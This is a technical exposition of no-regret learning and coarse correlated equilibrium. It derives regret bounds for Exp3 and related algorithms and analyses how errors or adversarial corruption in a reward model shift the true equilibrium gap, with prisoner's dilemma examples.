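# No-Regret Learning and Coarse Correlated Equilibrium When Rewards Are Unknown and Partly Controlled by an Adversary

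## Regret, coarse correlated equilibrium and learning from one's own reward

No-regret learning is a family of methods for choosing repeatedly among a fixed set of actions without a model of what produces the rewards. The learner may earn less than the best single action would have earned over the same rounds, but the shortfall per round shrinks towards zero however the rewards are produced. The idea goes back to James Hannan's work in 1957. Programs that set bids and prices in online markets use such methods, as did the programs that reached expert play in poker.

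When several no-regret learners play one another, their average behaviour approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, a concept that Hervé Moulin and Jean-Philippe Vial introduced in 1978. Loosely, this is a pattern of joint play in which no player would do better on average by committing beforehand to a single action. The result applies to the rewards that the learners receive, and many AI agents receive theirs from a reward model, a second system that scores what they do. The agent cannot inspect this model, and somebody else may be able to tamper with its scores. The players may then approach an equilibrium of a game that is defined by the scores and differs from the one that matters.

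### Regret and equilibrium

In a repeated game, the same players face the same choice for T rounds. In each round all of them pick an action at once, from at most K actions each. Write uᵢ(a, o) for the payoff to player i, between 0 and 1, when that player picks a and the others pick the combination o. If the actual choices in round t were aₜ and oₜ, player i's external regret is

Rᵢ(T) = max over b of Σₜ [ uᵢ(b, oₜ) − uᵢ(aₜ, oₜ) ].

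This is the reward of the best fixed action b in hindsight, minus the reward the player got. From here on, "regret" without a qualifier means external regret. It can be negative, since a player who switches actions at the right moments may earn more than every fixed action would have. A player is a no-regret learner if Rᵢ(T)/T goes to zero whatever the others do. The comparison keeps the others' actions fixed, even if they would have reacted to a change (policy regret counts their reactions).

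Swap regret uses a larger set of alternatives, consisting of every rule that replaces each action a with an action b that may depend on a. Replacing every action with the same b is one such rule, so swap regret is never smaller than external regret.

A coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) is a distribution over joint actions from which no player gains on average by committing beforehand to one fixed action. In the usual description, a mediator draws a joint action and tells each player their part, but the players must decide whether to obey before they hear it. If no player would gain even by deviating after hearing their part, the distribution is a correlated equilibrium, a concept Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. Every correlated equilibrium is a CCE. The CCE gap of a distribution is the most that any player could gain on average by switching to a fixed action, and it is zero in an exact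 CCE.

*The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) uses a version of rock-paper-scissors to show that a CCE need not be a correlated equilibrium. A win gives a player 1, a loss gives −1, and a tie gives both players −6. Suppose the players alternate between scissors against paper and paper against scissors, so that each averages 0. Playing rock in every round would also have averaged 0, while always playing paper would have averaged −3.5 and always playing scissors −2.5. Neither player therefore has any external regret, and the pattern is a CCE. But a player who had kept scissors and played rock in place of paper would have won every round. Each player's swap regret is therefore 1 per round, so the pattern is not a correlated equilibrium.

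Learners with vanishing swap regret exist. In a construction by Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour, which Hartline presents, K ordinary no-regret learners run side by side, one for each action. The player mixes actions so that the probability of delegating the round to learner a equals the probability of playing a. Each learner then has to keep regret low only on the share of play assigned to its own action. The guarantee per round worsens moderately, by a factor of about √K.

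### The folk theorem

Let μ be the empirical distribution of play, which gives each joint action the share of the T rounds in which the players chose it. For any player i and any fixed action b,

E_μ[ uᵢ(b, o) − uᵢ(a, o) ] = (1/T) Σₜ [ uᵢ(b, oₜ) − uᵢ(aₜ, oₜ) ],

because averaging over μ is the same thing as averaging over rounds. Now take the largest value over b. The left side becomes the most that player i could gain by a fixed deviation from μ, and the right side becomes Rᵢ(T)/T. Taking the largest value over players gives

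CCE gap of average play = maxᵢ Rᵢ(T)/T,

or zero if every regret is negative. If all players are no-regret learners, the right side goes to zero and average play approaches the set of CCE.

This completes the proof, which *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) and *Optimistic Mirror Descent Either Converges to Nash or to Strong Coarse Correlated* (Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues, 2022) both call folklore. The displayed equation is an identity, so it holds for any sequence of play, however the actions were chosen. Learning algorithms matter only because they make the right side small.

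Average play approaches a set but need not settle on any one point in it, and actual play need not settle at all. In Hartline's rock-paper-scissors game, two players who take turns best-responding to each other cycle forever through the six combinations that are not ties, while their average play converges to a correlated equilibrium. This correlation needs no mediator or communication. Even if the players randomise independently in every round, the average over rounds is correlated when their probabilities change together over time.

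In two-player zero-sum games, the average strategies of no-regret learners approach a Nash equilibrium, in which each strategy is a best response to the other. In general games, no known method finds a Nash equilibrium in reasonable time, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. This is a major reason researchers settle for CCE.

### A prisoner's dilemma

A small game makes the quantities concrete. Two agents each cooperate or defect, and an agent's reward is as follows.

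| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 0.6 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Defection gives an agent 0.2 more reward than cooperation, whatever the other agent does. The best fixed action in hindsight is therefore always defection, and an agent's regret is 0.2 times the number of rounds in which it cooperated. Dividing by the number of rounds, T, shows that with a CCE gap of e, each agent cooperates in at most a fraction e/0.2 of the rounds. For example, a gap of 0.01 allows at most 5% cooperation. If the gap is zero, neither agent ever cooperates, so mutual defection is the only CCE.

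The agents then earn 0.2 each, although 0.6 each was available. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns what one player could gain by deviating alone. An equilibrium in that sense can be bad for every player.

In this game vanishing regret fully determines behaviour, which is unusual. *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play* (Viossat and Zapechelnyuk, 2012) points out that the set of CCE is typically large and may even contain play that uses only strictly dominated actions, meaning actions that do worse than some alternative whatever the others do. For example, two drivers each choose left or right and earn 1 each if they match and 0.1 if they do not. Each may also throw away 0.1. Suppose both always throw away the 0.1 and always match, half the time on the left and half on the right, so that each earns 0.9 per round. A driver who had instead kept the money and always chosen left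 would have matched in only half of the rounds and earned 0.55 on average. The same is true of always choosing right, and no fixed action does better. Regret is therefore negative and this play is a CCE, although both drivers waste money in every round.

In the prisoner's dilemma, defection beats cooperation in every round, so the fixed deviation "always defect" achieves the whole gain. The driving game has no such action. Plain left is better than wasteful left and plain right is better than wasteful right, but replacing both wasteful actions requires a swap rule, and external regret covers only fixed deviations. Swap regret here is 0.1 per round.

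According to *Auctions Between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (2021), learning algorithms do not end up at such equilibria if their play converges and they are "mean-based", which means that they rarely play actions whose average reward so far is clearly worse. The limit is then a CCE in which no player uses an action that is weakly dominated against what the opponent actually plays. Many common algorithms are mean-based, but convergence is a strong assumption. Without further assumptions on the learners, no sharper prediction is available. *Equilibria under Dynamic Benchmark Consistency in Non-Stationary Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) restates the theorem and proves, for a related class of policies, that any CCE can emerge from some combination of them.

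### Exp3: learning from one's own reward

A learner must randomise to have vanishing regret. If its rule is deterministic, an adversary can predict its next action, give that action reward 0 and give every other action reward 1. The learner then earns nothing, while some fixed action earns at least half of the available reward.

The standard randomised method is exponential weights, also known as Hedge. The player gives each action a weight that grows exponentially with the action's total reward so far, and draws an action with probability proportional to its weight. Hartline bounds the expected regret over T rounds with K actions by 2√(T ln K), so the bound depends on the number of actions only through a logarithm, and the regret per round falls like 1/√T. About (log K)/ε² rounds bring the CCE gap down to ε. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) derives this count for smooth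 fictitious play, a closely related procedure.

Exponential weights require full information, meaning that after each round the player must learn what reward every action would have given. An agent that sees only the reward of the action it took has what the literature calls bandit feedback, named after a gambler choosing among slot machines. Exp3, which Peter Auer and colleagues introduced, needs only bandit feedback. Each round of Exp3 has four steps.

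1. Turn the weights into probabilities. With a small exploration share γ, action a gets the probability p(a) = (1 − γ) · w(a)/Σw + γ/K.
2. Draw an action from these probabilities, play it and receive its reward r.
3. Form an estimate for every action. The action just played gets r divided by its probability p, and every other action gets 0.
4. Multiply the weight of each action by exp(η · estimate), where η is the learning rate.

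The third step, importance weighting, is central to the method. Suppose an agent cooperates with probability 0.1 and would receive 0.6 for it. In one round out of ten, on average, the estimate for cooperation is 0.6/0.1 = 6, and in the other nine it is 0, so the mean is 0.6, the actual reward. Dividing by the probability makes up for the rounds in which the agent learned nothing about cooperation, so the estimates are right on average for all actions, including those the agent seldom tries.

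They are also noisy, and the noise sets the regret. The calculation is shortest for a version that works with losses (1 minus the reward) and needs no extra exploration. The analysis of exponential weights bounds expected regret by

(ln K)/η + (η/2) · E Σₜ Σₐ pₜ(a) · [estimated loss of a in round t]².

With full information, the inner sum is at most 1. With importance weighting, an action's term is p · (loss/p)² = loss²/p when the agent draws that action, which happens with probability p, and 0 otherwise. The expected term is therefore loss², which is at most 1, so the expected sum over K actions is at most K. The bound becomes (ln K)/η + ηKT/2. Choosing η = √(2 ln K/(KT)) balances the two terms and gives √(2KT ln K), the bound in *Explore no more* (2015). Seeing one reward instead of K thus raises the regret bound by a factor of about √K. A cruder proof, which Hartline and Slivkins both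 give for teaching purposes, uses only the largest possible size of an estimate and gives regret of order T^(2/3).

For the prisoner's dilemma over 10,000 rounds, the regret bound is about 167, or 0.0167 per round. Each act of cooperation adds at least 0.2 to regret, so an agent running Exp3 will cooperate in at most 8.3% of rounds on average. Over a million rounds, this limit falls to 0.83%. The agent doesn't need to know the payoff table, what the other agent did, or even that there is another agent.

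### One run of the game and the average over many

When opponents react to an agent's play, a bound on its expected regret can fail to bound its regret in individual runs. Suppose an agent earns 0.5 per round and, depending on its first few draws, the opponent plays so that either action A would have earned 0.6 in every round and B 0.4, or the reverse. If both cases are equally likely, neither action beats the agent's play in expectation. But in every run one of them beats it by 0.1 per round, so the run has a CCE gap of at least 0.1.

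Pseudo-regret is expected regret measured against each fixed action separately, and the Exp3 bound √(2KT ln K) applies to this quantity. Against an oblivious opponent, who fixes everything in advance, the best action in hindsight is the same in every run, so pseudo-regret against that action equals expected regret against the best action in hindsight. The two are also equal in the prisoner's dilemma, where the best fixed action is always to defect, but not in games generally. Bistritz, Zhou and colleagues (2021) explain why in *No Weighted-Regret Learning in Adversarial Bandits with Delays*: a player's rewards depend on the other players' actions, which depend on that player's own past actions. Each player therefore faces an adaptive adversary, even if the others intend no harm, and the theorem needs regret bounds that hold against such an adversary.

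Bistritz and colleagues state their convergence result for the expected distribution of play, and suggest averaging many independent simulations to approximate a CCE. That is sensible for computing an equilibrium, but an agent in deployment gets only one run. The useful guarantee is then a high-probability bound, under which the regret against the best action for that run is small with probability at least 1 − δ. If each of n players has such a bound, all n bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − nδ, and the identity above gives a bound on the CCE gap of the realized play.

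Plain Exp3 does not guarantee this, because its estimates fluctuate too much. An action with probability 0.001 can produce an estimate of 1,000 in a single round. Two well-known algorithms fix this. In Exp3.P, also from Auer and colleagues, the learner keeps up some uniform exploration and adds a small bonus to every estimate, larger for actions it rarely samples. In Exp3-IX, the learner divides the loss by p + γ instead of p, which caps the estimate at 1/γ and makes it slightly too low on average. *Bandits on graphs and structures* (2026) describes this as "merely pretending to explore", because it controls the estimates without changing how the learner chooses actions, as explicit exploration would. *Explore no more* proves that the resulting estimates are, with high probability, optimistic about every action at once, and that this is enough to keep regret of order √(KT log K), with an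 additional term that grows with log(1/δ).

The phrase "average play" has a smaller ambiguity. Some authors average the actions that the players drew. Others, including Slivkins and Anagnostides and colleagues, average the product of the players' mixed strategies in each round. The two averages agree in expectation. They can differ in a single run, but since the players draw independently given the past, the differences in each round behave like fair bets and mostly cancel. With probability 1 − δ, the gain from any fixed deviation is the same under both averages up to an error of order √(log(K/δ)/T). This is no larger than the regret of Exp3-type learners, so either average works below.

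### What the theorem assumes

The proof is short enough to show where each assumption enters.

- The payoffs are fixed. The same joint action pays the same in every round. Otherwise an average over rounds is not an average over a single game.
- The set of players is fixed, and so are their actions.
- Every player has vanishing regret. The CCE gap is a maximum over players, so a single player with large regret keeps it large. The others' own inequalities still hold.
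- The players see their rewards correctly. The numbers that go into the learning rule are the payoffs in which the equilibrium is stated.

These conditions do not require the opponents to be stationary. Opponents may learn, change strategy, run a different algorithm or try to do harm, because a no-regret guarantee against adaptive adversaries covers all of these cases. Players do not need to know each other's payoffs, and their rewards may arrive late. Bistritz and colleagues proved that when feedback from round t is delayed by as much as t log t rounds, a suitably weighted average of play still converges to the set of CCE, even though ordinary regret may grow linearly in T.

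### Faster convergence under full information

Regret of order √T is the best possible against an arbitrary adversary, but players can do better when they all run the same smooth learning rule. Each player's rewards then change only as fast as the others' strategies, so the last round is a good forecast of the next, and "optimistic" algorithms exploit this by counting the latest rewards twice. Vasilis Syrgkanis and colleagues brought individual regret down to order T^(1/4) in 2015. With n players and d actions each, *Faster Rates for No-Regret Learning in General Games via Cautious Optimism* (Soleymani, Piliouras and Farina, 2025) reached n log² d log T by slowing a player's learning whenever its regret became too negative. *Constant Individual Regret in General Games* (2026) was the first to remove the dependence on T. *Constant regret in general games via higher-order optimism* (Abbadi,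 Laraki and Mertikopoulos, 2026) did so independently, with a bound of order n³ log² d. *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games* (Soleymani and Piliouras, 2026) then obtained 96√n(2 + log d) with a simpler rule. *Cautiously Adaptive Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* (Ha and Luo, 2026) matched the order √n log d with a variant of Hedge that also runs efficiently in very large games, such as those with many successive moves. With constant regret, the CCE gap falls like 1/T. For two players with two actions, however, Soleymani and Piliouras's constant is about 366, so Hartline's bound for plain exponential weights is the better guarantee for roughly the first 48,000 rounds. The more important limitation is that these rates require every player to follow the prescribed rule and observe the exact expected reward of all its actions, and an agent with bandit feedback can count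 on neither.

### Observed and true rewards

To discuss the last of the four assumptions, that players see their rewards correctly, we need to distinguish true rewards from observed ones. For a given agent, let rₜ(a) be the true reward for action a in round t, given what the others did. This is the payoff used to judge the outcome. Let r̃ₜ(a) be the observed reward, which the agent's reward model returns, or would return, for the same action. The true rewards define the true game, and the observed rewards define the observed game. The same history of actions therefore has a regret and a CCE gap in each game. Under bandit feedback, the agent cannot compute the regret or the CCE gap in either game from what it sees.

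The corruption budget C is the total amount by which an adversary may move observed rewards away from true ones over T rounds. There are two ways to count it.

All-action count = Σₜ maxₐ | r̃ₜ(a) − rₜ(a) |

Played-action count = Σₜ | r̃ₜ(aₜ) − rₜ(aₜ) |

In each round, the all-action count takes the largest change to the reward of any of the agent's actions, whether or not the agent played it. The played-action count takes only the change to the reward the agent received, so it never exceeds the all-action count. Both counts apply equally to unintentional errors in a reward model, without an adversary.

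The counts can differ widely. Suppose an adversary in the prisoner's dilemma adds 0.3 to the observed reward for cooperation in each of 10,000 rounds, and the agent cooperates in 500 of them. The all-action count is 0.3 × 10,000 = 3,000, and the played-action count is 0.3 × 500 = 150.

The adversary's timing also matters. A weak adversary must set the corruption of every action before the agent draws one, though it may know the learning rule, the whole history and the current probabilities. A strong adversary sets the corruption after seeing which action the agent drew. In the example, a strong adversary could leave the 9,500 rounds of defection untouched and add 0.3 only in the 500 rounds of cooperation. The agent would receive the same rewards, and both counts would come to 150.

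## A reward model with a bounded error

The mildest case is a reward model whose total error is bounded. Suppose that over T rounds an agent's observed rewards differ from its true rewards by a total of at most C under the all-action count. A no-regret learner then still has low regret on the true rewards, apart from an added term at most proportional to C.

### From observed regret to true regret

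Write dₜ(a) = r̃ₜ(a) − rₜ(a) for the error in the reward of action a in round t. For any fixed action b,

Σₜ [ rₜ(b) − rₜ(aₜ) ] = Σₜ [ r̃ₜ(b) − r̃ₜ(aₜ) ] + Σₜ [ dₜ(aₜ) − dₜ(b) ].

The left side is the true regret against b, and the first sum on the right is the observed regret against b. In the last sum, neither error in round t is larger than maxₐ |dₜ(a)|, so the whole sum is at most 2C. Taking the largest value over b gives

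true regret ≤ observed regret + 2C.

The factor 2 appears because an error can raise the reward of the action played and lower the reward of the better alternative in the same round.

*Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice* (Amir, Attias and colleagues, 2020) proves this inequality for a single learner. Like the identity behind the folk theorem, it follows from algebra alone and holds for any sequence of actions and errors. *Mechanism Design in Large Games* (Kearns, Pai and colleagues, 2013) proves a version for any family of deviations. True and observed swap regret therefore also differ by at most 2C, and the results that follow for coarse correlated equilibria also hold for correlated equilibria.

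If agent i has corruption budget Cᵢ, the folk theorem now gives

true CCE gap ≤ maxᵢ (observed regretᵢ + 2Cᵢ)/T,

or zero if the right side is negative. When all agents are no-regret learners in their observed rewards, only the corruption term survives in the limit. If no error exceeds e in any round, then Cᵢ is at most eT and the true CCE gap is at most 2e in the limit. If the total error grows more slowly than T, the gap goes to zero. For example, a reward model that is off by 0.3 for the first 1,000 rounds and accurate afterwards has C = 300. This adds at most 0.06 to the gap after 10,000 rounds and 0.0006 after a million. The observed rewards need not come from a fixed game, since only the true payoffs enter the final comparison.

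However, the learner's guarantee must hold for the observed rewards, so these must stay within the range the algorithm expects, here 0 to 1. Under bandit feedback, the reward model must also fix its output for every action before the agent draws one, because a strong adversary can defeat the usual bounds on observed regret.

### The prisoner's dilemma with errors

In the prisoner's dilemma, defection gives 0.2 more reward than cooperation whatever the other agent does. Errors of at most e can reduce this difference by at most 2e. If e is below 0.1, defection therefore stays dominant in the observed rewards, no-regret agents end up defecting almost always, and the true CCE gap goes to zero. The error only slows them down. With e = 0.05, each round of cooperation adds at least 0.1 to observed regret, so the Exp3 bound of 167 over 10,000 rounds allows cooperation in up to 16.7% of rounds, compared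 with 8.3% without error.

At e = 0.15, the reward model can reverse the order of the actions by adding 0.15 to every reward for cooperation and subtracting 0.15 from every reward for defection. An agent then observes the following rewards.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Agent defects | 0.65 | 0.05 |

In the observed game, cooperation now earns 0.1 more than defection. Both agents learn to cooperate almost always, and their average play converges to an exact CCE of that game. In the true game, each agent could gain 0.2 per round by always defecting, so the true CCE gap approaches 0.2. The agents cannot detect this gap from the rewards they observe.

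The general bound allows a gap of 0.3 here. But an error only slightly above 0.1 is enough for the reversal, and the true gap is then still 0.2, almost exactly 2e, so the factor 2 cannot be improved for no-regret learners in general. In this game, the limiting gap can jump from 0 to 0.2 when the error passes half the lead of the better action.

Despite the larger gap, the agents are better off for the mistake, since they truly earn 0.6 each instead of 0.2.

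### Errors that cancel

An error that is the same for all of the agent's actions has no effect on regret, however large it is, because the difference dₜ(aₜ) − dₜ(b) is then zero in each round. In general, the difference is never larger than the spread of the errors in that round, which is the largest error minus the smallest, so the sum of the spreads can replace 2C in the central inequality. If a reward model adds 0.3 to cooperation alone for 10,000 rounds, 2C is 6,000 but the spreads sum to 3,000. This error differs from the one in the table above by a constant 0.15, so it has the same effect on every comparison.

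With full information, exponential weights makes the same choices with or without such a shift, because the shift multiplies all the weights by the same factor. Amir and colleagues use this fact in their proofs. Exp3 applies the shift only to the action it draws, so its choices can change, but its regret bound still holds as long as the rewards stay in range.

The shift may depend on what the other agents do. In *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, Yorulmaz and Başar (2026) consider a mediator who tries to infer the payoffs of no-regret learners by offering them payments and watching how they respond. The mediator can learn each player's payoffs only up to a term that depends solely on the other players' actions, because such a term doesn't affect how the player's own actions compare with each other.

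This kind of error can still mislead an observer. Suppose the reward model subtracts 0.6 from an agent's reward whenever the other agent cooperates. The agent then observes 0 for cooperating and 0.2 for defecting, whatever the other does. All regrets and CCE gaps are the same as in the true game, but the observed rewards no longer form a dilemma. Mutual defection looks like the best outcome for both agents, although mutual cooperation actually gives each of them three times the reward.

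Changes of scale are also harmless in the limit. If the reward model halves every reward, true regret is twice observed regret, so it vanishes when observed regret does, even though the all-action count may be large.

Independent noise with mean zero mostly averages out, but a systematic error, where the reward model misjudges the same action in the same direction every time, does not. Kearns and colleagues add such noise to keep players' information private while an algorithm computes an equilibrium for them. For Laplace noise of scale σ and K actions, the noise adds at most σ√(24 ln(4K/β)/T) to regret per round over T rounds, with probability at least 1 − β. With two actions, 10,000 rounds, σ = 0.01 and β = 0.05, this bound is about 0.001, while a systematic error of 0.01 could add 0.02.

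### A loss that no learner can avoid

Amir and colleagues give a short argument that no algorithm, however cautious, can do better than a loss proportional to C. Suppose two actions have true rewards 1 and 0, and a coin toss decides which is which. For the first C rounds, the reward model returns the same number for both actions. This changes no reward by more than 1 per round, so it fits within the budget. The learner has no information about which action is better, so it loses 1/2 per round on average whatever it does, or C/2 in total. If the reward model returns 0.5 for both actions, it uses only half as much of the budget per round. It can then do this for 2C rounds, which raises the expected loss to C. The argument holds even if the learner has full information and knows C.

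A permanent error leads to a similar conclusion. In the prisoner's dilemma, an error of e = 0.1 can make the two actions look identical, with observed rewards of 0.7 when the other agent cooperates and 0.1 when it defects. The same observed rewards could come from a game in which cooperation truly earns 0.2 more than defection. An agent that cooperates in a share x of the rounds has a true regret per round of 0.2x in the prisoner's dilemma and 0.2(1 − x) in the other game, and at least one of these is 0.1 or more. No learner can therefore guarantee a true regret per round below e in every game. No-regret learners guarantee at most 2e in the limit.

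Corruption can add much less regret when regret is measured with the observed rewards. *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems* (Ito, 2021) explains when each measure is appropriate for a learner who combines the forecasts of several experts. Observed regret is appropriate if someone corrupts the forecasts themselves, because the learner then suffers the corrupted losses, while true regret is appropriate if the corruption affects only what the learner sees. Suppose that rewards are random, the best of N actions beats the next best by Δ on average, and the learner has full information. The best achievable regret is then of order (log N)/Δ + √(C(log N)/Δ) for observed regret and (log N)/Δ + C for true regret. With two actions, Δ = 0.2 and C = 300, the corruption terms are about 32 and 300, ignoring constants.

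Neither bound grows with T. Amir and colleagues prove that exponential weights with learning rate Δ/2 has true regret of at most 4(ln N)/Δ + 4C. The proof requires only that the best action lead by at least Δ, so it also applies to the prisoner's dilemma, where defection leads by 0.2 in every round. A full-information agent in that game has an expected true regret of at most 14 + 4C.

The form of the algorithm can matter too. Exponential weights can apply its current learning rate to each action's total reward (follow-the-regularized-leader) or update the previous weights using only the latest reward (online mirror descent). The two are identical if the learning rate is constant. If the rate falls over time, mirror descent gives early rewards more influence than later ones, and Amir and colleagues show that its true regret can then be of order C/Δ instead of C.

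A rough calculation explains the difference. Suppose the wrong action appears to lead by 1 in each of the first C rounds, after which the right action leads by Δ. Follow-the-regularized-leader takes about C/Δ rounds to recover and loses Δ in each, or about C in total. Under mirror descent with a rate that falls like 1/√t, the wrong action builds up a weighted lead of about 2√C, and by round t the right action has made up only 2Δ(√t − √C) of it. Recovery takes until about round C/Δ², and the total loss is about C/Δ, which for Δ = 0.2 is five times that of follow-the-regularized-leader.

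### When both play and observations are corrupted

*Corrupted Learning Dynamics in Games* (Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo, 2025) extends the analysis from one learner to a game. In each round, an algorithm suggests a mixed strategy to each player, who may play a different one. The player then observes, for every action, the expected reward against the others' mixed strategies plus an error. The total deviation Dᵢ is the sum over all rounds of the absolute differences between player i's suggested and actual probabilities. The corruption Cᵢ of player i's observations is the all-action count applied to expected rewards. Payoffs lie between −1 and 1.

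The player receives the true reward in Setting I and the observed reward in Setting II. Setting I fits cases where the error arises in communication, while Setting II fits payoffs that actually change over time. An agent with a faulty reward model is in Setting I if it is judged by its true rewards.

For two-player zero-sum games, the algorithm is optimistic follow-the-regularized-leader. Write g̃ₛ for the list of observed rewards in round s, one for each of the player's m actions. The suggested strategy for round t is the x that maximises

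⟨x, g̃₁ + … + g̃ₜ₋₁ + g̃ₜ₋₁⟩ + H(x)/ηₜ.

The first term is the reward that x would have earned so far, with the latest round counted twice. H is the entropy, which favours spreading probability over several actions. The learning rate is

ηₜ = √( (L/2) / (L + Σₛ₍<ₜ₎ ‖g̃ₛ − g̃ₛ₋₁‖²) ),

where L is the larger of ln m and 4, and ‖·‖ denotes the largest change to any action's reward. The rate thus depends on how much the observed rewards have moved. If both players follow the algorithm and see correct rewards, their strategies settle down, the sum stays bounded, and so does the slowdown. Corruption makes the rewards jump, and the learner becomes more cautious in response, without needing to know the amount of corruption.

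Earlier methods were less flexible. Syrgkanis, Luo and colleagues (2015), in *Fast Convergence of Regularized Learning in Games*, also protected optimistic learners against arbitrary opponents, but guaranteed only regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, once an opponent departed from the algorithm, even slightly. The new bound on a player's true regret in a zero-sum game is of order

√( (log(m₁m₂) + D₁ + D₂ + C₁ + C₂) · log m₁ ) + D₁ + C₁

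for player 1, where m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of actions. The square-root part never exceeds the order of √(T log m₁). For observed regret, the final C₁ drops out. The effects of corruption on player 1 are therefore as follows.

| Source of corruption | Effect on true regret | Effect on observed regret |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1's own deviations | Linear | Linear |
| Errors in player 1's observations | Linear | Square root |
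| The opponent's deviations or observation errors | Square root | Square root |

The proof uses an optimistic learner's regret bound, which has a positive part that grows with the square root of the movement in its observed rewards and a negative part that grows in size with the movement of its own strategy. The observed rewards move only because of changes in the opponent's strategy and corruption. In a zero-sum game, the two players' true regrets sum to at least zero, so adding their bounds limits the size of the negative parts and therefore the total movement of both strategies. Substituting this limit into each player's bound gives the result.

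### Many players and general payoffs

This argument fails in general games, including the prisoner's dilemma, because the players' external regrets may add up to a negative number. Swap regret is never negative, since one of the swap rules replaces every action with itself. Tsuchiya and colleagues therefore use the construction by Blum and Mansour, with one learner for each action, and give each learner its own adaptive rate. They also replace the entropy with a logarithmic barrier, which prevents probabilities from changing too abruptly in relation to their size. For n players with at most m actions each, player i's true swap regret is of order

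n m^(5/2) log T + m√( ((n + √m)D + √m·C) log T ) + Dᵢ + Cᵢ,

where D and C are now totals over all players. Since external regret is at most swap regret, dividing the largest of these bounds by T also bounds the true CCE gap. The result is stronger than a CCE guarantee, because average play also approaches the set of correlated equilibria if the budgets grow more slowly than T. Tsuchiya and colleagues expect that a similar bound for external regret is possible in general games, but do not prove one.

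The constants are large. For two players with two actions each, the analysis requires a learning rate of at most 1/724. At that rate, the barrier adds about 2,900 · ln T to the swap-regret bound, and the average of this term per round takes over four million rounds to fall to 0.01.

The advantage over ordinary no-regret learning is greatest when there is little corruption. In a zero-sum game of a million rounds with errors that total C = 100, an ordinary learner's bound has a term of order √T, or 1,000, while the adaptive bound is of order 100 if both players follow the algorithm. If the error is e in every round, C equals eT, and both methods leave a true gap of order e.

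These results all assume that the agent receives a full utility vector, with a reward for every action, in every round. An agent with bandit feedback could estimate these vectors by importance weighting, but the estimates jump between zero and large values even when the game is perfectly stable. The sum in the learning rate would then grow with T, and the agent would lose the fast rates. The central inequality still applies to such an agent. If the reward model's errors are set before each action is drawn, then with high probability Exp3-IX keeps true regret per round to order √(K(log K)/T) + C/T.

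### What the lower bounds match

Tsuchiya and colleagues also prove three lower bounds that apply to every learning algorithm. In the first, all true payoffs are zero and the rewards a player sees come only from corruption. No learner can keep its observed regret below the order of √(C₁ log m₁), which matches the square-root effect of observation errors. In the second, one action is worse than all the others by 1, and a player whose deviations force it to take this action loses an amount proportional to D₁. The third uses a game in which one player has two actions and the other has three. When a player deviates by D in total, at least one of the two players' suggested strategies must have regret of order √D.

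The argument with blank feedback shows that errors in a player's observations must have a linear effect on its true regret, but none of the three examples shows this. The examples are all two-player zero-sum games, so they do not establish whether the many-player bound's dependence on n, m and log T is optimal.

Stronger convergence is possible when players' interests conflict. *Pointwise Convergence in Games with Conflicting Interest* (Zhou, Dong and Wang, 2025) studies a class of games that includes two-player zero-sum games and harmonic games, in which the players' interests are opposed in a more general sense. In these games, optimistic learners' current strategies, and not only the averages of those strategies, approach the set of Nash equilibria. If players deviate from the algorithm, this remains true only if their deviations have a finite total over an infinite game, which rules out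 a constant deviation in every round.

### Rewards of unknown scale

Most of these algorithms need the range of the payoffs in advance, and a reward model's scores may have no known range. *Scale-Invariant Fast Convergence in Games* (Tsuchiya, Luo and Ito, 2026) removes this requirement. Its learners make the same choices if all payoffs are multiplied by the same positive number. In two-player zero-sum games, the learning rate has no built-in constant and depends on how much both players' observed rewards change, so in the main version the players must share some information. Without corruption, each player's regret is at most 80 times the difference between the largest and smallest payoff, for any T and up to about 80,000 actions. Adding a constant to all payoffs leaves this bound unchanged.

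The two-player version still guarantees that observed regret grows at most with the square root of the opponent's deviations and of observation errors. The many-player version achieves swap regret of order n^(3/2) m^(5/2) log T, times the payoff scale, by shrinking observed rewards whenever they are much larger than any seen before, but it loses the square-root guarantee. For general games with rewards of unknown scale, these methods therefore provide fast convergence only when players follow the algorithm and see their rewards correctly.

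### What a small gap is worth

A small true CCE gap does not by itself ensure a good outcome, as mutual defection shows. In the class of smooth games, which Tim Roughgarden introduced, it does guarantee a share of the best possible total. Let W(s) be the sum of all players' payoffs when they play the joint action s, and let OPT be its largest possible value. In the form that Syrgkanis and colleagues use, a game is (λ, μ)-smooth if there is a joint action s* such that, for every s,

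Σᵢ uᵢ(s*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≥ λ·OPT − μ·W(s).

The left side adds up what each player would get by switching alone to its part of s*, while the others keep to s. The condition therefore requires that these parts do reasonably well even when the others play something else. By the definition of regret, each player's average payoff is at least what its part of s* would have earned, minus its regret per round. Summing over players and applying the smoothness condition gives

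average welfare ≥ (λ/(1 + μ))·OPT − (1/(1 + μ))·Σᵢ Rᵢ(T)/T.

If the reward models of n no-regret learners are wrong by at most e per round, each learner's true regret per round is at most 2e in the limit. The errors then lower the guaranteed total by at most 2en/(1 + μ).

*Learning in Games* (2016) lists several important games with good constants. In congestion games whose costs rise linearly with use, no-regret learners' total cost is at most 2.5 times the optimum. For traffic made up of very many small users, the factor is 1.33, and in first-price auctions, welfare is at least 63% of the optimum. The corresponding calculation for linear congestion games shows that reward errors of e add at most 3e per player to the cost guarantee if each player's cost lies between 0 and 1. *On Last-Iterate Convergence Beyond Zero-Sum Games* (2022) proves that, with correct rewards, optimistic learners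 either come close to a Nash equilibrium in some round or achieve average welfare above the smoothness guarantee.

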